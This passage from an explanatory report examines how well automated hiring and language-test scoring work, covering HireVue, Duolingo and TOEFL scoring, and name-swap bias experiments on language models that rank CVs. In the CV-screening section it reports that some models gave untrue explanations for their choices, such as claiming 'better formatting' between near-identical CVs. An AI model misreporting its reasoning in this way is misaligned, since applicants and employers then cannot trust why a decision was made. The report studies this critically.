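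The comparison still mixes different jobs and different measures of performance. Testing whether the software does worse than people would require human ratings of the same interviews at the same workplaces, which the researchers didn't collect. The gap is about what one would expect if the software picks up only what human raters do, but less accurately. Its correlation with performance would then be around 0.66 × 0.32, or 0.21.

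HireVue's staff did most of the study, and it is unclear how much that should count against it. It was published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and includes several results unfavorable to the product. But the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, the interviews are proprietary, and the researchers don't explain why they chose these five workplaces from among HireVue's customers. If the company had more studies with weaker results, 0.24 would be too high. Nothing in the paper suggests that it did, but outsiders can't check.

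### Small group differences and strict cutoffs

Liff and colleagues measured group differences with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). In the development data, the differences by sex, age and race ranged from −0.14 to 0.06, and most were close to zero. A negative number means that women, older applicants or members of a minority scored lower.

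HireVue didn't have applicants' own demographic information for this test, so it used another model to guess their sex, race and age from video stills. In an earlier study, that model was 87% accurate for race. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which tends to make the differences between them look smaller than they are.

At the four workplaces where applicants had reported their own sex and race, the differences ranged from −0.20 to 0.10. The largest was between Black and White applicants for the maintenance job, whose score came from a single question about safety. By the usual conventions −0.20 is small, but its effect on who gets through depends on the cutoff. Suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread:

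| Share of White applicants who pass | Share of Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.69 |

The same scores satisfy the four-fifths rule with a lenient cutoff and fail it with a strict one. HireVue's statement that small score differences are likely to lead to very similar passing rates is therefore reliable only for employers who pass a large share of applicants. The study doesn't report the employers' cutoffs, so the table can't show what happened to the real applicants.

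### Personality and cognitive ability

University researchers rarely have access to a vendor's applicants, so they usually stage interviews. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, used three samples of mock interviews with 1,073 online workers and students. They built models that used words, voice and facial movements to predict five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. One set of models was trained to predict how people described themselves in a questionnaire, and the other to predict how observers described them after watching the videos.

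Scores from the models trained on observers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the ratings they were meant to predict, compared with 0.10 for the models trained on self-reports. The researchers then tested the models on interviews with different questions, because some vendors let employers write new questions for an existing model. The average correlation fell only slightly, to about 0.37, for the observer-trained models and was below 0.10 for the others. Extraversion was the easiest trait to score, with a correlation of 0.64 on new questions.

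A fairly simple explanation is that observers form their impressions from the same few minutes of video that the software processes, whereas people describing themselves draw on their whole lives. The better models therefore reproduce a stranger's first impression. Observers' ratings of conscientiousness had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's own ratings. In all three samples, people got higher conscientiousness scores if they talked more and used longer words. Conscientious people may prepare longer answers, but a talkative applicant could get the same benefit.

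A fourth sample of 99 students did the same interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. The observer-trained models had an average retest correlation of 0.50. The most consistent scores were for emotional stability from the models trained on self-reports, with a retest correlation of 0.76. But on new questions those scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with self-reported emotional stability, so they apparently measured something else consistently.

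Hickman and colleagues also checked whether models trained on different samples gave the same students similar scores. Across the two occasions, scores from the models trained on observers' ratings correlated at 0.66 for extraversion but only 0.05 for emotional stability. Two vendors could therefore give an applicant unrelated scores for a trait even if they used the same method and the same name for it.

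Hickman et al. (2022) had no job performance data. In one group of students, scores from the models trained on observers' ratings correlated with high-school grades at up to 0.22, but none of the correlations with college grades was statistically significant. The researchers advise employers to proceed cautiously, and the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology repeats this advice in its *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*.

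In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models on mock interviews to predict measured general mental ability, measured verbal ability and observers' impressions of intellect. Words gave the best predictions, and adding voice and facial movements didn't improve them, which fits HireVue's decision to drop both. But the three models picked up much the same behaviour, so they don't measure clearly distinct traits.

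Scores from the model trained on observers' impressions of intellect were more strongly related to other measures of ability and to outcomes than the impressions themselves were, probably because the model had removed some of the observers' random error (the $e$ in the equation above). A model's scores can therefore be more valid than the impressions it was trained on, but they will still reflect any bias the observers share.

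### Software that nobody built for interviews

Building a model from rated interviews is expensive, so some companies have used general-purpose software instead. An early example was IBM's Watson Personality Insights, which estimated personality from writing. IBM developed it with data from Twitter users who filled in personality questionnaires, and reported an average correlation of 0.33 between its estimates and their answers.

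Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, tried it on 166 transcripts of people talking about themselves for about three minutes:

| Trait | Correlation with self-ratings | Correlation with observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.01 |
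| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | −0.41 |

People whom observers considered calm tended to get higher scores for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. The researchers checked the documentation to confirm they had read the scale correctly, then asked IBM how the trait scores related to one another in its own studies. IBM wouldn't tell them, but said it planned to correct the problem in an update. The short recordings probably reduced accuracy, since IBM's software worked best with about 3,000 words. Employers using short video interviews would have had the same problem, though, and couldn't have known it from IBM's figure of 0.33.

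A newer method is to have a chatbot's language model score the interview transcript. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared several models' scores with human resources managers' ratings of the communication in interview transcripts. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo closely matched the managers' ratings on qualities such as fluency, coherence and politeness. This match doesn't show how well the high scorers would do the job.

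*Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated interviews with 685 people. Without special training, they predicted personality traits about as well as a model built for the purpose, and sometimes better. But their accuracy varied by trait, they showed some biases, and their retest reliability was insufficient. Both GPT models are now several generations old, and current ones may well do better, but an employer would still need to test the exact model and instructions it uses.

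## Validation studies of machine-scored language tests

Machine-scored language tests, like scored video interviews, use software that learns to predict the marks human raters would give. The makers of the language tests publish more, though. Duolingo, which makes the language-learning app, and ETS, the US organisation that runs TOEFL, both release figures on reliability and on agreement with human raters. But their own staff produced most of these figures, and some of the sharpest criticism comes from rival test companies.

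### From a recording or an essay to a band

Suppose the payroll clerk takes the Duolingo English Test at home. In one task she reads a question and has 90 seconds to answer it aloud. As in a video interview, software transcribes the answer and extracts features, here from both the words and the sound. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, the company's technical manual, give an example for each quality the software scores:

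| Quality | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity in meaning between the question and the answer |
| Coherence | A language model's estimate of the coherence mark an expert would give |
| Vocabulary | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | Average number of layers in the structure of a sentence |
| Fluency | Words per second |
| Pronunciation | The speech recogniser's confidence in its own transcript |

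If she says 180 words in 90 seconds, her fluency feature is 2.0. For content, the software compares the question and the answer as lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, much as a CV ranker does with a CV and a job posting:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same things. A badly argued answer can still score well on this measure.

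In the simplest version, a model then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{mark} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

The developers fit the weights to human raters' marks for earlier answers.

Automated scoring of essays is similar, but needs no speech recognition. According to the *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025), the features used for a task in which candidates write an email include the number of sentences, similarity to the question, sentence variety, grammatical errors and signs of politeness such as "would" and "might".

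The last step converts the marks to a scale. Duolingo combines them into speaking, writing, reading and listening subscores, each from 10 to 160, and averages the four for the overall score. TOEFL marks 11 speaking tasks from 0 to 5, for up to 55 raw points, and converts the total to a band from 1 to 6 in half steps. *A banded score scale for the TOEFL iBT test* (Papageorgiou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to set the boundaries for speaking and writing, language experts compared candidates' answers with the levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which run from A1 for beginners to C2. Band 4 corresponds to B2, a common minimum for university admission.

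In seven of TOEFL's 11 speaking tasks, the candidate repeats a sentence, so repetition accounts for 35 of the 55 raw points. In the writing section, 10 of the 20 raw points come from putting scrambled words in order.

### What people still mark

| Test | Who marks speaking and writing |
|---|---|
| Duolingo English Test | Software |
| TOEFL | Software, with people marking answers it can't score confidently and checking a random sample |
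| PTE Academic | Software, with people also marking the content of some answers |
| Versant | Software |
| IELTS | For speaking, a trained examiner who interviews the candidate |

Automated language tests still require a lot of human work. At Duolingo, experienced English teachers rate the answers used to check the software, and human proctors review each session for cheating before the company releases a score.

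It is harder to say how much of the TOEFL is scored by people. According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026), an AI engine scores speaking and writing, while human ratings are used for training and oversight. But Manna also writes that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. Ren and Blackhurst (2026) complain that ETS hasn't specified how much people are involved. Their report, *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, was published by IELTS, a competitor.

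Pearson (2025) announced that human experts would take a larger part in PTE Academic, working alongside its AI to catch copied or unoriginal answers. The experts use the same scales as the software and don't see the candidate's name or photograph, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. Memorised answers are a weakness of automated scoring because a candidate can recite one fluently, with good grammar and advanced vocabulary.

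Ren and Blackhurst make a related objection to TOEFL. A candidate can raise features such as the number of sentences by writing more, even if the extra sentences barely address the task. In the speaking interview, ETS asks human markers to look for relevant, developed answers, but none of the features it lists directly measures relevance. ETS describes its lists as examples, so the engine may use other features. The risk probably grows over time, because a crude feature can correlate quite well with quality until coaching schools teach candidates to inflate it.

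Pearson also sells Versant, a family of automated tests that employers use to screen applicants for call-centre work and other jobs that require spoken English. Ren and Blackhurst compare TOEFL's new repetition task to early versions of Versant, which critics called inauthentic because candidates could do well without expressing anything of their own. Defenders of repetition tasks argue that they do reveal something about proficiency, because people struggle to hold a long sentence in memory unless they can process its grammar. But a call-centre worker also has to find out what an upset customer wants, and repeating sentences won't show whether an applicant can do that.

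### Reliability and agreement with human raters

| Measure | Duolingo | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, overall score | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Reliability, speaking | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Reliability, writing | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Reliability, reading | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reliability, listening | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Software and human raters, speaking | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Two human raters, speaking | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Software and human raters, writing | 0.85 | 0.86 |
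| Two human raters, writing | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Duolingo and ETS measured different kinds of reliability. Duolingo's researchers studied people who took the test twice within seven days between July 2024 and June 2025. Because people who retake a test aren't typical of all candidates, the researchers weighted the sample to match first-time candidates in country, first language, age, sex and scores. ETS used a field test conducted before the new TOEFL launched in January 2026 and measured how consistently people performed across the questions in one sitting. This doesn't measure how much a candidate's band would change on another day, so Duolingo's figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to retake a test.

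Duolingo's overall score has a reliability of 0.96, but its standard error is 4.4 points, so about 95% of results should fall within 9 points of a candidate's true score. Duolingo reports scores in steps of five, so a candidate could easily land a step too high or too low. For listening, the margin is about 17 points. Duolingo states on its blog that every subscore has a reliability above 0.90, but the figure for listening in the manual is 0.87.

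Some universities and governments set a minimum score for each skill. Naismith and colleagues tested whether each of Duolingo's four subscores is a better guide to a candidate's ability in that skill than the overall score is. The speaking subscore was, but for listening, reading and writing the overall score was the better guide. Duolingo reports all four subscores anyway because its customers want them and governments require them, and it tells users about the limitation.

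On agreement with human raters, the software seems to do about as well as a second person, except in TOEFL speaking. But the comparison flatters it. ETS compared its software with the average of two raters, which is less noisy than one person's mark. If $r$ is the correlation between two raters, the ceiling on the software's expected correlation with their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The benchmark for TOEFL writing is 0.96, and the software reached 0.86. For speaking, the benchmark is 0.99, and the software reached 0.89. The software therefore falls about 0.10 short of the benchmark in both, even though its writing result looks as good as a human rater's.

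Naismith and colleagues argue that Duolingo's similar figures show that its software scores speech on the same qualities as human raters, with the same weights, but the figures don't establish this. If better speakers usually talk faster, a program that measured only speed could agree fairly well with raters who were listening to the argument. It would score slow, thoughtful speakers too low and fast speakers with little to say too high.

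### What a correlation with another test proves

Duolingo also compares its scores with competitors' scores. In a 2022 study, the correlation with TOEFL was 0.71 among 328 people who sent in official score reports. It was 0.82 for those who took TOEFL at a test centre but only 0.61 for those who took it at home. With groups of 183 and 145 people, chance is an unlikely explanation. The home group may have had a narrower range of ability, or cheating may have made some scores less accurate. Naismith and colleagues don't explain the difference.

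In 2024 the company collected 1,943 IELTS reports from people who had taken both tests within 90 days:

| Score | Correlation between Duolingo and IELTS |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.73 |
| Speaking | 0.68 |
| Listening | 0.57 |
| Writing | 0.54 |
| Reading | 0.53 |

These results are good evidence that the tests measure overlapping abilities. A test of typing speed wouldn't correlate at 0.73 with IELTS results, which depend partly on a live conversation. But two tests can also agree because they share a flaw, such as rewarding people who are used to exams. The correlations for single skills are also low enough that many candidates would rank quite differently on the two tests.

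A correlation also can't show whether a test's scores are too high or too low overall. If Duolingo added 10 points to everyone's result, these correlations would not change, but the share of candidates reaching 125, a typical requirement at a selective university, would rise from roughly a quarter to two-fifths.

Universities therefore use concordance tables, which match scores on one test with scores on another. Duolingo built its TOEFL table from 1,423 pairs of scores, 1,095 of them from people who reported their own TOEFL result. The researchers adjusted the self-reported scores using candidates who had also supplied an official report.

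TOEFL then changed to a version that has shorter texts and no longer asks candidates to write about a lecture and a reading passage together. Ren and Blackhurst argue that the new version measures something substantially different, so universities could misjudge applicants if they keep using old tables. Duolingo responded to the change of scale in February 2026 by saying that its existing tables remain the most defensible option and promising more research as new data arrive. ETS says the test still measures the same academic language ability, but Papageorgiou and colleagues acknowledge that they linked the old and new scales partly by indirect methods, using data from before the launch.

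All three have a commercial interest. The IELTS argument still seems stronger than Duolingo's on this point, because a table based on the old TOEFL can't show how people do on the new one. To settle the matter, researchers would need scores from people who took both current tests.

On the new TOEFL scale, band 4 covers old totals from 72 to 85, and band 4.5 starts at 86. A university that used to require 80 now has to choose a lower or higher standard, though ETS will print a comparable score on the old scale for two years.

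### Duolingo scores and university grades

*Examining the predictive validity of the Duolingo English Test* (Isaacs, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether high scorers do better at university, which the evidence above doesn't show. It followed 1,881 students who entered University College London (UCL) with Duolingo scores in autumn 2020 (1,389 postgraduates on taught courses and 492 undergraduates) and compared them with 2,650 students admitted with IELTS and 430 admitted with TOEFL. Duolingo commissioned and funded the study, but some of the results were unfavourable to its test.

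The correlations between test scores and first-year grades were weak for all three tests:

| Test | Postgraduates | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Duolingo | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| TOEFL | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| IELTS | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The figures turned negative when the subjects were combined, and they don't mean that better English harms a student's grades. UCL sets lower language requirements for some science and engineering courses, which also award higher grades. Undergraduates in physical sciences and engineering arrived with an average Duolingo score of 121 and earned an average grade of 70, while those in social sciences and humanities averaged 132 and 65. Within each of the three subject areas the researchers compared, the correlations between scores and grades were slightly positive, from 0.07 to 0.12, though none was statistically significant.

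The study also had no grades for people who weren't admitted, and UCL required at least 115, 125 or 135, depending on the course. The researchers corrected for this range restriction with a standard formula:

$$r_c = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among enrolled students and $u$ is the spread of scores among all test takers divided by the spread among those who enrolled. For postgraduates, the correction raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.20, which implies that scores varied a little more than twice as widely among all test takers as among those who enrolled. The correction assumes that scores and grades would be linked in the same way for people UCL turned away, which nobody can check. The 0.20 shouldn't be compared with the 0.18 for IELTS, which the researchers lacked the data to correct.

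The more worrying result for Duolingo is that students admitted with its test earned lower grades than IELTS and TOEFL students placed at the same level. Among postgraduates whom the test companies' own tables placed at C1, those admitted with Duolingo had an average grade of 65.8, compared with 68.1 for IELTS and 69.7 for TOEFL. Undergraduates at C1 showed a similar gap. Chinese postgraduates considered separately did too, so the larger share of Chinese students in the Duolingo group doesn't explain it.

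One possible explanation is that Duolingo's C1 boundary was too low. But UCL had only begun accepting the test in March 2020, so these students may have applied late, and late applicants may be weaker. Duolingo is also cheaper, so it may attract poorer students, who tend to get lower grades for other reasons. Isaacs and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They suggest that universities may need to set a higher cutoff for Duolingo or give students more support.

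The study covers a year when most teaching was online because of the pandemic, and its students took an older version of the Duolingo test, without today's extended speaking and writing tasks. But few people were coaching candidates for the test in 2020, so its scores may have been a purer measure of English than they are now.

Duolingo cites newer research with better results, in which its own researchers compared students at four US universities who had been admitted with Duolingo (541 students), IELTS (557) or TOEFL (448). Average grades at these universities, on the US four-point scale, ranged from 3.48 to 3.72 for the Duolingo students, 3.47 to 3.75 for IELTS and 3.50 to 3.78 for TOEFL, with no significant differences. Naismith and colleagues conclude that Duolingo scores are equally effective at predicting success, but the figures don't support that conclusion, because the three groups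 could have identical average grades even if scores didn't predict grades within any group. The figures do suggest that those universities' cutoffs let in similar students, which answers part of the concern raised at UCL.

McGehee and Isbell, whose work was still under review when the manual appeared, also found that students admitted with Duolingo scores at a large US university earned grades comparable to their peers'. In a separate 2024 study, Isbell and colleagues asked professors, staff and students to rate how understandable test takers were and how ready they were for academic work. The manual reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.89 between these ratings and Duolingo scores. This is probably the manual's best evidence that the scores reflect the English students need at university, though the raters judged readiness, not later performance.

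Research on how scores on the new TOEFL relate to grades has to wait until students admitted with those scores have finished some courses. Manna lists such studies among ETS's plans for after the launch.

### Accent and first language

Speech recognition tends to work less well on accents that are rare in the recordings used to train it. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

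where $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of words the person actually said. In the clerk's 180-word answer, a rate of 5% would mean 9 errors and a rate of 15% would mean 27. Some of those errors would turn correct sentences into ungrammatical ones, so her grammar and vocabulary features could suffer even if she had made no mistakes.

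Pronunciation scores are even more vulnerable to problems with speech recognition. Duolingo gives the recogniser's confidence in its transcript as an example of a pronunciation feature, so an accent that the software handles badly can directly lower the score. Some of this penalty is legitimate, because a university has good reason to care whether people can understand a student. But a recogniser may have trouble with an accent that most lecturers would follow easily.

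A difference in average scores between two groups doesn't prove that this has happened, because the groups may have had different schooling or different reasons for taking the test. At UCL, Chinese postgraduates averaged 125 on Duolingo's test, compared with 130 for other postgraduates, and also earned lower grades. This is compatible with a real difference in proficiency, but admissions choices or the subjects they studied could also have contributed.

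Researchers can investigate score gaps between groups by having people and software mark the same recordings. Suppose that human raters give one group an average of 3.5 and another 3.0, while the software gives them 3.5 and 2.7. The software's gap is 0.3 wider because it scored the second group lower than the raters did. This is most likely a scoring error by the software, although the raters could have been too generous. If the software had also given 3.5 and 3.0, it would not have widened the gap, but it might have copied the raters' prejudice against the second group's accent. Using raters who know many accents helps to address this problem. Duolingo says it selects raters with varied linguistic backgrounds, and ETS employs raters who learned English as a second language.

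A high overall correlation can't replace this comparison. Suppose the software's scores correlate at 0.890 with human raters' scores, and it then begins marking 3% of candidates half a standard deviation too low because of their accent. If those candidates are otherwise typical, the overall correlation falls only to about 0.887, which still rounds to 0.89. Duolingo's candidates have 148 first languages, which means many language groups are small enough that a similar error would barely change the overall correlation.

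ETS has compared TOEFL's automated scoring across first-language groups. Manna reports that Lu (2025) found no unfair disadvantage for the major groups with large enough samples in the field test. That is reassuring for those groups, but Manna does not say how large the differences were. The comparison also leaves out speakers of many languages. In ETS's field test of reading and listening tasks, only 145 of the 5,744 participants spoke Arabic as their first language and 39 spoke French.

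Duolingo's manual gives one correlation between software and human raters for speaking and one for writing, without dividing candidates by first language. It describes a different check, called differential item functioning, which looks for questions that are harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A common form of the analysis is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\theta + cG$$

where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the candidate's ability and $G$ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other. If $c$ is clearly different from zero, the question favours one of the groups. Duolingo runs such analyses by nationality, sex and age, among other things, and revises or removes questions with large differences that it can't justify. Naismith and colleagues don't report how many questions this affected.

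The method works well for a single unfair question, such as a reading question about baseball. It is less suited to a fault that affects every spoken answer, because researchers usually estimate ability from the test itself. If the software marked a group down on all speaking tasks, the group's estimated ability would also fall, and no single task would look especially unfair. ETS's published example, Wang (2021), is also limited because it compares men and women instead of speakers of different first languages. It flagged 21 of 1,454 tasks, including 10 of the 189 speaking tasks, a much higher rate than the 5 of 624 in reading. Reviewers concluded that none of the 21 had biased content, but a content review wouldn't detect a problem in how software processes voices.

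Accents can affect listening scores too, because candidates who grew up hearing the accent in a recording have an advantage. ETS compared candidates' responses to AI-generated and human voices and found similar reactions across groups defined by sex, age, experience with English and other characteristics, though Manna doesn't list first language among them.

Pearson tells PTE candidates that their accent won't be judged and that its human markers don't know where they come from. Hiding a candidate's name and country is a sensible protection against prejudiced markers, but it doesn't stop a speech recogniser from making more mistakes with some accents than with others.

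## Controlled experiments on models that rank CVs

CVs usually include the candidate's name when a model ranks them. To find out whether the name affects the result, researchers run name-swap tests, in which they change only the name and compare the scores. Economists used the same method to study human employers long before researchers applied it to models.

### The name-swap test and its ancestor

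In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on fictitious CVs they had sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with names like Emily and Greg got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, and applicants with names like Lakisha and Jamal about 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

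Software is easier to test than employers, who might notice if the same CV arrived twice. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles each. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, and the model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The gap in callback rates is then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, $c$ is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and $n$ is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so white-named applicants had an advantage of 2.1 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs the name made no difference.

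This design changes only one thing between otherwise identical CVs, so differences in CV quality can't explain a difference in ranking. If a company's records show that its software passed fewer Black applicants, by contrast, the company can argue that their CVs were weaker on average.

Controlled experiments are limited because the researcher chooses the model, the instructions and the CVs, which may not match any product in use. A commercial ranker might delete names before scoring, or combine a model's score with keyword filters. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they can suggest social class.

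### What the 85% counted

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which match CVs to job postings by comparing lists of numbers that represent the texts. They used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put each of 80 names in turn at the top of every CV, each name associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. All the names had the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American.

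In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each job description. For each model and occupation, they tested whether one group appeared among the selected CVs more often than chance would explain. The results favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Every test comparing white men with Black men favoured white men.

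The 85% is the share of tests that favoured white names, not the size of the advantage. A test counts towards that share if the gap is statistically significant, however small it is. Suppose a ranker selects 1,000 of 10,000 CVs with white names and 900 of 10,000 with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant ($z$ is 2.4), so the test counts as favouring white names. If the ranker had selected only 100 CVs with Black names, the impact ratio would be 0.10, but the test would still count only once.

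Kyra Wilson and Caliskan went back to the data with two colleagues to measure the size of the gaps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for white men and Black men from one of the models, GritLM. Among the top 50 candidates in each ranking, the impact ratio averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.04 to 1. It was below 0.8 in 55% of rankings and below 0.666, a threshold the researchers based on statistical significance, in 21%.

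So nearly half of the individual rankings comparing white and Black men satisfied the four-fifths rule, even though white men had come out ahead in every original test. The gap could appear so consistently in those tests because each one pooled the results for many job descriptions. For each ranking, the researchers divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group was behind. The average ratio of 0.763 therefore shows that the two groups were often selected at quite different rates despite having identical CVs, but it doesn't show how far Black men trailed overall.

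### Whether models pick the better CV

A model could ignore names and still rank candidates badly. Earlier researchers had mostly checked models' choices against human ratings or past hiring decisions, which may be wrong. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by building pairs of CVs in which one was deliberately made better than the other.

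Researchers started with 186 real job descriptions in 25 job categories, mostly in technology and sales, and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications in each. They had a model write a CV that met all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a worse CV, and added the same number of preferred ones to make a better CV. The better CV therefore had everything the other had, plus something the employer had asked for.

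Nine models then compared the CVs in random order and could either choose one or abstain. Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct choices "criterion validity", but nobody in the experiment did a job, so "correct-choice rate" describes it better:

$$\text{correct-choice rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the model chose the better CV}}{\text{all pairs in which one CV was better}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, did best, with an average of 96%. Seven of the nine show how much the results varied. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for CVs that Claude wrote and the higher one for CVs that Google's Gemini wrote:

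| Model | Correct choices, CVs one qualification apart | Correct choices, three apart | Abstained on equal CVs (software jobs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

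The closer pairs matter most in practice, because in a large pool many applicants will be only one qualification apart.

The rate counts an abstention as an error, and for most models more than 80% of errors were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the worse CV in about 3 pairs in 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored worse than a coin toss on close pairs because it mostly declined to choose. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B has a similar overall rate, but it chose the worse CV in nearly one pair in five, so it would do far more damage in a hiring process.

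An employer with one interview slot can't leave two applicants tied. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose, the best three tended to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another good model may help less than an employer would expect.

Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the better CV had an extra sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models abstained. Many recruiters would ignore that sentence too. In another, seven of eight models declined to choose between a candidate with a computer science degree from Harvard and one who listed no education, which was arguably reasonable because the job accepted "equivalent practical experience" in place of a degree.

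In other ways the test was too easy. When the researchers added and removed qualifications in real CVs from Reddit, the correct-choice rate for software jobs fell by 9 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 92%, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped to 43%. The experiment also leaves out a choice recruiters often face, between an applicant with a better degree and one with more experience, because it has no correct answer to score.

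Castleman and colleagues also built pairs of equally qualified CVs by rewording one CV and giving the two versions different names, or different awards that revealed race and sex. A good ranker should abstain from choosing between them. Across all the jobs, most models abstained less than 90% of the time, and revealing race or sex through awards generally made them choose more often. Their explanations were sometimes untrue, such as "better formatting" when both CVs had much the same layout.

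### Which groups the models favour

When the models had to choose between equal CVs, they chose white men least often, the reverse of what Wilson and Caliskan had found. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Some models had a clear preference even when they could abstain. On equal pairs for nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black applicant 37% of the time and the white applicant 14%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each 1% of the time.

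Several other recent experiments point the same way. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher ratings for women, Black applicants and people with degrees in hiring, credit and housing decisions. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of their 14 models to favour white applicants significantly. In this selection of their results, a positive number means an advantage for white or male applicants, in percentage points:

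| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap between the sexes, 5.80 points in favour of women. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

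Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers, but comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead when selection rates differ. If a model selects half of the white-named applicants, a gap of 2.1 points gives an impact ratio of 0.96. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points gives a ratio of 0.67, because the employers in their study called back few applicants.

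Some studies since 2024 do not fit the new pattern. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports that An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which removed names from CVs but left cultural clues, found that models generally ranked Chinese and white applicants highest and Indian and Malay applicants lowest. A model that treats Black and white Americans equally may therefore still disadvantage groups that most US tests leave out.

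Comparing two groups can also miss an effect that they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included a CV with no name. Adding either a male or a female name lowered one Gemini model's score for an underqualified applicant and raised a Claude model's score for a well-qualified one.

### Why the results conflict

Developers may have trained the bias against Black applicants out of their models and, in some cases, overcorrected. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they gave every model the same profiles and instructions. But they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about a whole generation. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that Tamkin and colleagues had already found favouritism towards women and minorities in 2023. A model's age also can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.3 70B came out only four months after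 Llama 3.1 8B and had no significant racial gap. Gao and colleagues did not examine how developers had trained the models, so overcorrection remains a plausible guess.

Castleman and colleagues tested three wordings of the instructions. For most models, the rate of correct choices changed by only a few percentage points, but for Gemma 3 12B one rewording cut it from 96% to 69%, mainly because the model abstained more.

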